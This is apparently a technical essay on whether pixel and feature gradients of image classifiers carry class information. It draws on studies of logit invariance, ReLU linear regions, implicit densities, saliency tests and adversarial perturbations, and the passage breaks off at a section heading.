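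How much information the logits lose depends on the size of the network. *Make it SING* (2026) studies changes to the features that leave the logits almost unchanged. Such changes exist whenever the final layer's weight matrix $W$ has a direction $\delta$ with $W\delta \approx 0$. ResNet-50, -101 and -152 have 2,048 pooled features and, if trained on ImageNet, 1,000 logits, so they have at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have only 512 pooled features, so the 1,000 logits will generally determine the features exactly, and one could recover them by solving a linear system with more equations than unknowns.

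In ResNet-18, then, the pooled features and the logits contain the same information. The probabilities contain nearly all of it too, since they determine the logits up to a common shift. Yet the reported ARI is 0.30 for ResNet-18's predictions and 0.95 for its gradient weights. If the gradient weights are weight rows, they contain less information than the predictions but score far higher. The k-means result must depend on how the vectors are arranged.

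For example, suppose a network gives one picture of a snail a "snail" probability of 0.95 and another only 0.35, with the remainder spread thinly over hundreds of classes. It also gives a picture of a frog a "frog" probability of 0.35, with the remainder spread in the same way. The distance between the two snails' probability vectors is about 0.60, but the distance between the uncertain snail and the uncertain frog is only about 0.49, so k-means may well put the two uncertain pictures together. Replacing each vector with the weight row of its top class improves the clusters by removing the network's uncertainty, so that the two snails become identical and the frog moves away.

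The comparison with features may have a similar problem. Gradient weights are averages over positions, but the paper does not specify whether the features were averaged in the same way. Without averaging, two pictures with the same animal in different places would have quite different feature vectors.

The replacement discards a great deal, because a weight row can only identify one class out of 1,000 (at most about 10 bits of information), whereas logits also describe what the picture looks like. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed pictures from the logits of two ResNet-152 networks, an ordinary one and a robust one (trained to keep its predictions under small worst-case changes to the image). Interpolating between the logits of two pictures also gave natural-looking reconstructions, which changed gradually from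 one picture to the other. A reconstruction model can add plausible detail that isn't in the logits, so the reconstructions alone don't show exactly how much information the logits contain.

Probes measure more directly how much the logits reveal about an image. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on the logits for that word. From the "yes" and "no" logits alone, the probes could detect little about the image beyond whether it was blurred or noisy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on these two logits identified the object's colour 14% of the time, against 12% by chance. A probe on the highest 30 to 40 logits was right 84% of the time, almost as often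 as one on the model's best hidden layer (85%). For the object's size, accuracy rose from 56% to 73%, compared with 89% for the hidden-layer probe.

Probes could also read properties from these logits that the question had not mentioned. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell that a person was present in an ordinary photograph when the question was about something else. The probe was at chance with two logits and 92% accurate with several hundred. Most of the information that did not affect the answer was in the lower-ranked logits. These models choose among a whole vocabulary, so the numbers won't carry over to a ResNet, but the comparison between two logits and several dozen is a good guide to what one loses by keeping only the top class.

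Logits also don't capture some visible differences between images. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) constructed "logit metamers", which combine the logits of one image with the remaining content of another. A metamer looks different from the first image, but the classifier gives both the same logits. Any gradient that depends only on the logits would also be the same for both.

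### Missing controls

The most useful control would be to replace each image's gradient with the weight row of its predicted class and rerun k-means with the same settings. If the ARI is as high as before, the gradients add nothing beyond the predicted classes. Weight rows are better than bare class labels because they preserve the similarity between classes such as snails and slugs, which k-means could use in the original experiment.

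One could also differentiate the "snail" logit for every picture, including the frogs. Jethani and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of class-dependent methods, for finding out what raises or lowers the probability of one particular outcome. It also avoids selecting the top class for each picture. At the output of the last block, all the gradients would be identical, so the clusters would disappear. Before the last ReLU, any remaining clusters would have to come from the mask.

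This control works only with logits, because the softmax makes the gradient of any class's probability depend on the predicted class. Suppose the network is nearly certain that a picture shows a frog. The gradient of its "snail" probability with respect to the pooled features is then very short, but it points along the "snail" row minus the "frog" row. Clustering by cosine similarity, which ignores length, will therefore still group the picture with the other frogs.

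Misclassified pictures could show whether a gradient contains information beyond the prediction. Suppose the network classifies a snail as a frog. If the gradients are weight rows, the snail's gradient is identical to those of the frogs. A gradient that includes the mask could lie closer to those of the other snails, which would be evidence that it contains information about the true class that the prediction lacks. The blog post's pictures are probably too easy for this test, since ResNet-50's perfect ARI leaves no picture in the wrong cluster. The post does not report how often the networks misclassified the pictures.

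Harder photographs would also allow a comparison that doesn't rely on clustering. One could train a linear probe to predict the true class from the logits alone, and another to predict it from the logits and the gradient together. If the second is no more accurate on new photographs, the gradient adds no information about the true class that a linear classifier can use.

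## The gradient at the pixels

Just before the last ReLU, the gradient of the top logit is the predicted class's weight row with a mask that depends on the image. Continuing back to the pixels adds another mask at every layer, and between the masks the gradient passes through the weights of each layer. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write this out for fully connected networks. Let $W_l$ be the weight matrix of layer $l$, and let $D_l(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is active on image $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is not. Then

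$$\nabla_x z_c(x)^{\top} = w_c^{\top}\, D_L(x)\, W_L \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 .$$

The pixel gradient depends on the class only through $w_c$ and on the image only through the masks. For two images with the same top class, the gradient computation starts from the same row $w_c$, but the results usually differ if different units are active.

### Linear regions

As long as no unit switches on or off, the masks stay fixed and every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the images with a given activation pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. The proof goes layer by layer. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are linear in the pixels, so each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Once the first layer's pattern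 is fixed, the inputs to the second layer's ReLUs are also linear in the pixels, and the same holds for each later layer. The region is the set of images that satisfy all these conditions.

Inside each region the network is an ordinary linear classifier,

$$z_c(x) = g_c(x)\cdot x + b_c(x),$$

where $g_c$ and $b_c$ are constant within the region and change from one region to the next. The pixel gradient of $z_c$ is therefore exactly $g_c(x)$. Stacking these vectors for all classes gives the region's matrix, which is the Jacobian of the logits, and the gradient of the top logit is one of its rows. A linear classifier is the special case with a single region. Convolutions, pooling and skip connections also preserve this structure, as Croce and Hein note, so it covers ResNets. Smooth alternatives to the ReLU do not produce regions, and the gradient then varies continuously.

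Small networks have few regions. Chu and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing, each with ten hidden units and so at most 1,024 activation patterns. They found 78 patterns in the network that separated ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that separated coats from pullovers. About half of the test images they sampled had exactly the same gradients as their nearest neighbour. This sharing almost disappears in larger networks. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that even in simple networks trained on MNIST, fewer than 1% of images share a region with another image. Nearly every image therefore has its own gradient at the pixels, unlike at the last feature layer.

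### A network with two hidden units

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, and a network has to decide whether there is an edge between them. One hidden unit is active when the left pixel is brighter by more than 0.2, and the other when the right pixel is:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - 0.2).$$

The logits are $z_{\text{edge}} = 2a_1 + 2a_2$ and $z_{\text{plain}} = 1 - a_1 - a_2$.

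| Image | Pixels | Hidden units | Logits (edge, plain) | Top class | Pixel gradient of the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0 | 1.2, 0.4 | edge | (2, −2) |
| B | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.4 | edge | (−2, 2) |
| C | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.8 | plain | (−1, 1) |

On image A only the first unit is active, so $z_{\text{edge}} = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.4$ and the pixel gradient is (2, −2). On image B only the second unit is active, and the pixel gradient is (−2, 2). The two images have the same top class, the same logits and the same gradient with respect to the hidden units, (2, 2), but their pixel gradients have a cosine similarity of −1.

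Image C lies in the same region as A. The region's matrix has the rows (2, −2) for "edge" and (−1, 1) for "plain". C's top class is "plain", so its gradient is (−1, 1). This points the same way as B's gradient, although B's class is "edge". Clustering by cosine similarity would put B and C together and leave A on its own.

A linear probe on these gradients would also fail. They are all multiples of (1, −1), and the multiples are −2 and 2 for "edge" images and −1, 0 and 1 for "plain" ones (0 when both units are off), so no single threshold separates the classes. A probe that could use the gradient's length would succeed, because the gradients for "edge" images are longer.

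The pixel gradients also contain information that the logits don't. A and B have identical logits, but their pixel gradients show which pixel is brighter, while their gradients with respect to the pooled features do not.

### What the predictions leave undetermined

Srinivas and Fleuret object to logit gradients because adding the same function to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. The objection is more serious at the pixels, where the function can vary from image to image in any way. Adding $q(x)$ to every logit adds $\nabla q$ to every logit gradient. The table shows two choices of $q$ for the edge detector.

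| Image | Top class and its probability | Original gradient | After adding $10(x_1 + x_2)$ | After subtracting $z_{\text{plain}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | edge, 0.69 | (2, −2) | (12, 8) | (3, −3) |
| B | edge, 0.69 | (−2, 2) | (8, 12) | (−3, 3) |
| C | plain, 0.60 | (−1, 1) | (9, 11) | (0, 0) |

Adding ten times the total brightness to both logits makes all three gradients similar, with cosines of at least 0.92. Subtracting the "plain" logit from both instead fixes that logit at zero, which is a common way to write a two-class classifier. Every image classified as "plain" then has a gradient of zero, which makes the predicted class easier to read from the gradient. The original network and both modified versions make identical predictions on every possible image.

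Only the differences between classes' gradients stay the same. In all three versions, the "edge" gradient minus the "plain" gradient is (3, −3) for A and C and (−3, 3) for B. This holds in general because $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so if two networks give the same probabilities everywhere, their logits can differ only by a function that is the same for every class. Croce and Hein's formulas for the decision boundaries inside a region also contain only differences between rows of the region's matrix.

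For any finite set of distinct images, a smooth $q$ can be chosen to have any desired gradient at each image. Choosing $q$ this way could give every test image the same top-logit gradient, which would erase the class identity, or make each gradient encode the true class. Neither change would affect the network's accuracy, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient of a single logit contains class information.

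Ordinary training leaves less freedom than this. In a network with a linear final layer, the average logit over the classes is $\bar w \cdot h(x) + \bar b$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight row, which the training loss leaves fixed. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as one of several conservation laws that follow from symmetries of the network, much as conservation laws in physics do. With 1,000 classes and independent initial weights centred on zero, $\bar w$ starts at about 3% of the length of a single row, and weight decay then shrinks it. The average logit is thus nearly constant, which gives

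$$\nabla z_c \approx \nabla \log p_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \nabla \log p_j .$$

The right-hand side depends only on the probabilities, so in such a network the predictions determine the logit gradient. The example of an arbitrary $q$ mostly describes a network that someone has tampered with.

Even so, training constrains this gradient only loosely. The sum gives equal weight to every class, including those with negligible probability. If a wrong class's probability falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, the loss hardly changes, but the log probability falls by 4.6. Two networks trained equally well could differ greatly in how these small probabilities vary with the pixels.

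### The implicit density account

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why the gradients of trained networks look orderly at all. Their explanation treats the classifier as a model of the images themselves, with the joint density

$$P(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that normalises the density. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax probabilities, so this density agrees with the classifier's predictions. Since $Z$ does not depend on the image, $\nabla z_c$ is the gradient of $\log P(x \mid c)$, which statisticians call the score. It shows how to change the image so that it becomes more probable as an image of class $c$. Adding $q$ to the logits multiplies the density by $e^{q}$ (up to normalisation), which alters how common each image is supposed to be but not which class it belongs to.

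Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, use the same density to split the logit gradient in two:

$$\nabla z_c = \nabla \log p_c + \nabla \log P(x), \qquad P(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}{Z}.$$

The first part comes from the prediction. The second comes from the density, is the same for all classes, and is the part that $q$ can change. For image A, the gradient (2, −2) splits into (0.93, −0.93) from the prediction and (1.07, −1.07) from the density. When the classifier is nearly certain of its top class, the first part is close to zero, so almost all of the top-logit gradient comes from the second. Any information about the class in the gradient of a confidently classified image must therefore come mainly from the density part.

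Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look orderly when this implicit density resembles the true distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied how close the resemblance was. One version used score matching, which trains a density by fitting its gradient and so avoids computing $Z$. In practice, this means comparing each image's logit with that of a slightly noisy copy, and training the network to place real images near peaks of the density. A second version used anti-score-matching to make the resemblance worse. A third penalised long gradients.

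For the GAN-test, they then started from random images, changed the pixels to raise a chosen class's logit, and had a separately trained classifier try to identify the class from the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

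The network with anti-score-matching was more accurate than the one with score matching, but the images made from its gradients were recognisable far less often. This is good evidence that higher accuracy can accompany less class identity in the gradients of trained networks, as well as in constructed examples. The evidence about image representations is indirect, though, because the GAN-test measures images made from noise by many gradient steps towards a class that the experimenters chose. A single gradient at a real photograph might contain more class information, or less.

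The link between score matching and better gradients is also somewhat inconsistent. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of two training settings, and seven of them had a GAN-test score below the ordinary network's 59.47%, though training had largely failed in two of those seven. Changing one setting tenfold raised the score from 40.72% to 73.39% in one case, while accuracy rose by only about one point.

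Srinivas and Fleuret also tested whether the gradients pick out the pixels that matter. They replaced the pixels that were least relevant according to the gradient with the image's mean value, then measured how much accuracy remained. Networks trained with score matching or the length penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one trained with anti-score-matching kept the least. The best networks might simply tolerate altered images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the experiment, using each network's gradients to choose the pixels but measuring accuracy on the same ordinary ResNet. Gradients from the score-matched and length-penalised networks still identified unimportant pixels better than the ResNet's own did. A gradient from one network can evidently contain information about the image that is useful for another.

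These results support the claim that a better implicit density gives more orderly gradients, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary networks have a good implicit density. The ordinary ResNet assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, a basic failure for a model of photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret also do not explain why training for classification would produce a good density, or why penalising gradient length, which is not designed to produce one, beat score matching on the GAN-test. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent may act as a mild penalty on gradient length.

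Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared classifiers' gradients with an independent estimate of the score from a diffusion model, a generator that makes images by removing noise step by step. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the activations of another network and tracks human judgement fairly well. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of three kinds of robustness training. For each kind, the gradients resembled the score least in weakly robust networks and most at intermediate robustness, and the resemblance fell again when the training became so strong that accuracy dropped. The density account therefore seems to describe moderately robust networks better than ordinary ones.

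Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the relevant structure is that of the "signal", the part of an image that distinguishes the classes, rather than that of the whole image. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the background contributes equally to the density of both classes and cancels out of the probabilities. The probability gradient of an ideal classifier is then zero on the background. A logit gradient could still be nonzero there, because of the part of the density that all classes share. They acknowledge that the distinction between signal and background breaks down when there are many varied classes and the background indicates the class. They also note that the diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier.

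### Comparing regions as points

Sattelberg and colleagues studied how pixel gradients are arranged on MNIST. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, a small convolutional network, an Inception-v3 and a ResNet-152. For each of the ten outputs separately, they computed the gradient $g_c(x)$ and constant $b_c(x)$ at every training image and treated the pair as a point. They then clustered the points with k-means, replaced each test image's pair with the nearest cluster centre, and recomputed the logits from the centres.

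| Clusters per output | One hidden layer | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.03% | 98.07% | 99.08% | 98.92% |
| 1 | 86.79% | 67.66% | 9.74% | 14.32% |
| 10 | 92.31% | 86.39% | 96.60% | 81.66% |
| 100 | 94.34% | 93.82% | 96.89% | 84.58% |
| 1,000 | 95.08% | 95.86% | 96.95% | 89.82% |
| 10,000 | 95.54% | 96.96% | 97.52% | 93.81% |

With one cluster per output, each class has a single average gradient and the network becomes a linear classifier. This works fairly well for the network with one hidden layer, whose gradients resemble an ideal shape for each digit, like the templates of a linear classifier. Inception's average gradients are useless as templates and give only chance accuracy, but ten clusters per output restore its accuracy to 96.60%. Although nearly every image has its own gradient, the gradients fall into a small number of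 groups that preserve most of what the network does.

The experiment uses the same outputs for every image, so selecting a top class cannot have created the groups. It is close to the control proposed for the clustering experiment, which differentiates the "snail" logit for every picture. Inception's jump may occur because the ten clusters for each output roughly match the ten digits, so that even the gradient of the "3" logit is enough to tell a 4 from a 7. However, Sattelberg and colleagues do not report which digits fall in which cluster, and some of the class information could come from the constant $b_c(x)$, which is part of each point. The clusters are also not a simpler network that could replace the original, because choosing the nearest centre requires the image's own gradient.

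They also fitted a linear map, by least squares, from one network's points to another's, and classified test images with the mapped gradients and constants. Accuracy ranged from 88.68% (Inception to the network with one hidden layer) to 98.38% (ResNet to Inception). The lowest figure is only slightly above the 86.79% that the same target network reaches with one average gradient per class. With Inception and ResNet as targets, average gradients score only 9.74% and 14.32%, but mapped ones score at least 90%, so the source network's points must contain information about the particular image that a linear map can transfer.

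Sattelberg and colleagues caution that all four networks approximate the same function with the same loss, that MNIST is nearly linear, and that similar accuracies can hide real differences. A top-class gradient uses only the point belonging to the predicted digit for each image, and their experiment leaves out this selection. In the network with one hidden layer, the average gradients for the ten outputs differ enough to classify most digits. Clusters of its top-class gradients could therefore reflect which output was selected as well as what the image contains.

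## Tests for class information in pixel gradients

In a large network, nearly every image has its own pixel gradient, but the differences between these gradients could be mostly noise. To look for class information in them, researchers have checked which pixels have large gradients, changed the class whose score they differentiate, and trained new networks on images altered along the gradient. Each test detects a different kind of information.

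### Large gradients and informative pixels

Saliency methods usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a procedure they call DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and compute, for every image, the pixel gradient of the predicted class's logit.
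2. Rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient.
3. Make two new datasets. One keeps the top k% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom k%.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each dataset, and subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top ones.

The retraining is necessary because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels blank. A positive score means large gradients mark the more informative pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average.

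Shah and colleagues varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged over five runs. For a fully connected network trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the score was positive at every k below 100%. On pictures of clothing, a similar network did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. The results were worst for the larger networks, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes. Both scores were negative for k below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for learning the class than those with the largest.

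They repeated the test on robust models, which they trained on images with small alterations chosen to increase the loss as much as possible. These models had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the alterations used in training. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, robust models scored about 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary ones.

A negative score is surprising, but it may partly reflect how the pixels are arranged. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so 10% of the pixels scattered over the whole picture can give a network more information than 10% packed into a few patches. If large gradients cluster more than small ones, the bottom pixels have an advantage unrelated to how the original network used them. The retrained networks can also detect which pixels are blank, and because this pattern depends on the predicted class, it could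 leak the label. Both datasets have such patterns, so the subtraction probably removes some of the effect.

DiffROAR also ignores the sign of the gradient. In the two-pixel edge detector of the previous section, the gradient always has the same magnitude at both pixels, so the pixel ranking is arbitrary and the expected score is zero. The signs still show which pixel is brighter. A network can therefore fail this test even though its gradients contain information about the image, and perhaps about its class.

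### BlockMNIST

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they did know. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

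Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on this task. Blanking the uninformative block changed almost no predictions, so the networks were evidently using the digit. The ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. This held for both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an image's gradient highlights the places where informative features occur, both in that image and in others. They call this feature leakage. It differs from label leakage in that the unwanted information comes from the rest of the training set rather than the choice of class. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and left the lower block mostly blank, as the explanation predicts.

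A network can have a large gradient at a block it doesn't need, because the gradient describes the effect of adding a small amount of brightness, whereas blanking the block removes the existing pattern. If a network has learned that a stroke in the lower block can be part of a 1, a faint stroke there may raise the logit for 1 even when the actual digit is in the upper block.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified data. Each image has $d$ blocks, and the class signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. For a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, they showed that some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient with the same length on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the others. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal in this dataset, but not which block contains it in a given image. The theorem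 concerns the gradient of the loss and proves only that such a classifier exists. They also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on data of this form, with ten blocks of one pixel each, and again found equal weights on the five relevant pixels.

On the simplified data, the ordinary network's gradient is thus a template, like a linear classifier's, even though the network could have learned something more specific.

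### Choosing another class for the same image

A gradient that did not change with the class could not help explain why a network chose one class over another. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) took 1,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random, and computed a map for each class with a VGG19 network. They averaged the distance between the two maps over the images. This distance was much larger for plain gradients than for Deconvnet and guided back-propagation, two methods that alter the backward pass and whose maps hardly changed with the class.

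The choice of rule also matters for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards by dividing it among each unit's inputs. Deng and colleagues found that the variant they tested was sensitive to the class. But in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), the same general method produced identical maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a photograph of both animals.

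However, a large distance is weak evidence of class information in the image. A linear classifier passes this test because its gradients for two classes are different rows of its weight matrix, but neither row depends on the image. Differences in scale can also produce a large distance. Deng and colleagues observed this with another method, deep Taylor decomposition, which for some images gave one class a map of zeros and the other an ordinary map. After looking at individual examples, they classed that method as insensitive despite its fairly large average distance.

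Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, asked whether the gradient distinguishes a class from its closest competitors. They subtract the other classes' gradients, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability:

$$\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

This is the probability gradient divided by $p_t(1-p_t)$, so computing it takes a single backward pass from the softmax output. They compared it with the plain logit gradient and with two simpler contrasts. The mean contrast subtracts the average gradient of all other classes, and the max contrast subtracts only the gradient of the strongest competitor.

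To compare these directions, they changed each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images slightly according to the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and measured the effect on nine convolutional networks. Raising the logit did not reliably raise the class's probability or the accuracy. The weighted contrast raised both the most. (The accuracy could rise consistently only if the target was the true class, so the label probably entered the images through the choice of target.)

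A class's logit can rise without much change in its probability. Suppose that the logits of two dog breeds have the pixel gradients (3, 1) and (3, 0). A step of 0.1 times the first gradient raises the first breed's logit by 1.0 and the second's by 0.9. The gap grows by only 0.1 because most of the first breed's gradient concerns what the breeds have in common. A step of the same length along the difference between the gradients, (0, 1), raises the first logit by 0.32 and leaves the second unchanged, so the gap grows by 0.32.

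The mean contrast also tests the common-shift argument. If all classes' gradients shared a large component, subtracting the average of the other classes would remove it and change the direction considerably. But Wang and Wang found that the Grad-CAM maps with mean contrast were almost the same as the original ones. This is expected if the network's average logit is nearly constant, because the gradients of all $C$ classes then sum to about zero and the mean contrast only multiplies the original gradient by $C/(C-1)$. The overlap seems to be between similar classes, not all of them.

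Wang and Wang also computed Grad-CAM maps from logits and from probabilities for a VGG-16 network that classifies CUB-200 bird images by species. They selected images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. In each image, they kept the pixels with either positive or negative map values and blurred the rest. They then measured the relative probabilities of the two most likely classes, $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$ for the top class and the remainder for the second. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. In both studies, the relative probabilities for the unaltered images were about 0.71 for the top class and 0.29 for the second.

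| Class and pixels kept | Logit map, Wang and Wang | Probability map, Wang and Wang | Logit map, Eriksson and colleagues | Probability map, Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top, negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second, positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second, negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With logit maps for the second class, the relative probability rises from 0.29 to about 0.4 whichever pixels one keeps, perhaps just because blurring makes the network less certain. The logit map highlights the bird but contains very little information about which parts favour the second species over the first. The probability map separates these parts clearly, but its four rows are not independent evidence. When two classes have nearly all the probability, the positive pixels in one class's map are roughly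 the negative pixels in the other's. The measure also favours the probability map, since it tests for the contrast that this map is designed to show.

Eriksson and colleagues largely reproduced the main results. The weighted and max contrasts raised probability and accuracy, while the plain gradient and mean contrast mainly raised the logit. They also extended the method to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. But they had to correct the published formula for altering the images, and learned from the original researchers that the largest change per pixel had been 0.003, not 0.001. Their heat maps also had much larger negative areas than the original paper describes, so they blurred equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of map to keep this from affecting the comparison.

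### Gradients compared with known class differences

The bird experiments show that the choice of class matters, but nobody knows what the correct map for each species would look like. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) made synthetic data for which the correct map is known, using 32-by-32-pixel images that imitate brain scans. Each of the three classes has a template of six small active squares, some shared with other classes, and each image is a template plus random noise. For an image from class A, the gradient of the probability of class B should resemble template B minus template A, because adding that difference would turn the image into one from class B.

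They measured the correlation between the gradient and this difference, pixel by pixel. The correlation was higher for a small neural network than for a linear classifier, and adversarial training (the method used for robust models) raised it further, although every model classified the test images perfectly. Adding random noise during training did not raise it. They also compared the gradient of the correct class with that class's template minus the average template, and the correlation was again highest with adversarial training.

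The same ordering appeared in real data from the Human Connectome Project, where the networks had to infer which of seven tasks a person was doing from a map of brain activity. The reference maps were differences between the same person's average activity in different tasks. The robust network's gradients correlated most strongly with these maps, followed by the ordinary network's and then the linear model's. The ordinary network's accuracy (98.39%) and the robust network's (98.07%) did not differ significantly. Two networks can thus be equally accurate even though one has more class information in its gradients.

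The deep networks' advantage over the linear model may come from less noisy gradients, on both the brain data and the synthetic data. On the brain data, the deep networks' gradients could also contain details of each person's brain activity, whereas a linear model's probability gradient depends on the image only through the probabilities. But such details can't explain the advantage on the synthetic data, where the correct map is the same for every image of a class. These experiments still show more than a distance between maps does, because the gradients change with the class in the right direction.

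### Learning a class from small perturbations

Another way to test whether gradients contain class information is to train a new network on images altered using those gradients. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually computed from gradients, that makes a classifier predict a wrong class. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Ilyas and colleagues (2019) perturbed images towards chosen target classes and relabelled each image with its target. A perturbed picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but would still look like a dog to a person. Classifiers trained on these images were still highly accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

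A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. It decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. For each of $n$ images $x_i$, toss a coin to choose a new label $t_i$, and add $\varepsilon t_i w$ to push the image towards that label. Now train a second linear classifier on the altered images with the new labels, starting from zero weights. Its first training step is along

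$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i\,(x_i + \varepsilon t_i w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i x_i + \varepsilon w .$$

The labels $t_i$ are unrelated to the images, so the first term averages out as $n$ grows, while $\varepsilon w$ remains. With 50,000 images of length 10, the first term has a typical length of about 0.045, compared with 0.5 for the perturbations. The second classifier therefore learns a direction close to $w$ and classifies ordinary images much as the first one did.

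The second classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images shows that the perturbation towards "cat" resembles something that real pictures of cats contain. Label leakage alone would not explain this accuracy. Any mark that depended on the chosen label, such as a coloured dot in a corner, would let the classifier learn the altered training set, but it would not help on ordinary test images, which don't have the mark.

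However, the perturbation may contain no information about the image it is added to. In the linear example it is always $\varepsilon w$ or $-\varepsilon w$, whatever the image shows, and the second classifier still succeeds. Learning from perturbations shows that the gradient direction for a class contains information about the features a network associates with that class, but not that an image's gradient contains information about the image beyond its predicted class.

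Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) extended the theory to simple neural networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually perpendicular samples. It shows that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a network to generalise. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary samples, except in certain regions. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removes the restriction on the data but assumes very wide networks. It proves that classifiers trained on the mislabelled images make the same predictions as classifiers trained on correctly labelled clean images. These theorems make the effect much less mysterious, but they don't cover the deep networks used in practice.

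A perturbation is also often the result of many gradient steps. The corrected procedure in the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues is typical:

$$x^{n+1} = x^n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\phi(x^n)\big),$$

after which they limit the total change at each pixel. Here $\phi$ is the gradient or contrast in use, and the procedure recomputes it at every step. As the image moves, hidden units switch on and off, so later gradients can come from different linear regions. Suppose that the procedure takes ten steps of 0.001, and that the gradient at some pixel is positive in six of them and negative in four. That pixel ends up only 0.002 brighter, whereas one step of 0.01 would have changed it by the full amount. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign changes by 0.01 either way.

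Taking many steps acts somewhat like averaging the gradient over nearby images, so directions that persist across those images are preserved better than directions specific to one region. If the persistent directions are the ones related to the class, the resulting perturbation will contain more class information than a single gradient. Taking the sign also discards the relative sizes of the gradient at different pixels. A strong result for iterated perturbations is therefore only indirect evidence about the gradient at the original image.

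### Why robust models' gradients resemble the object

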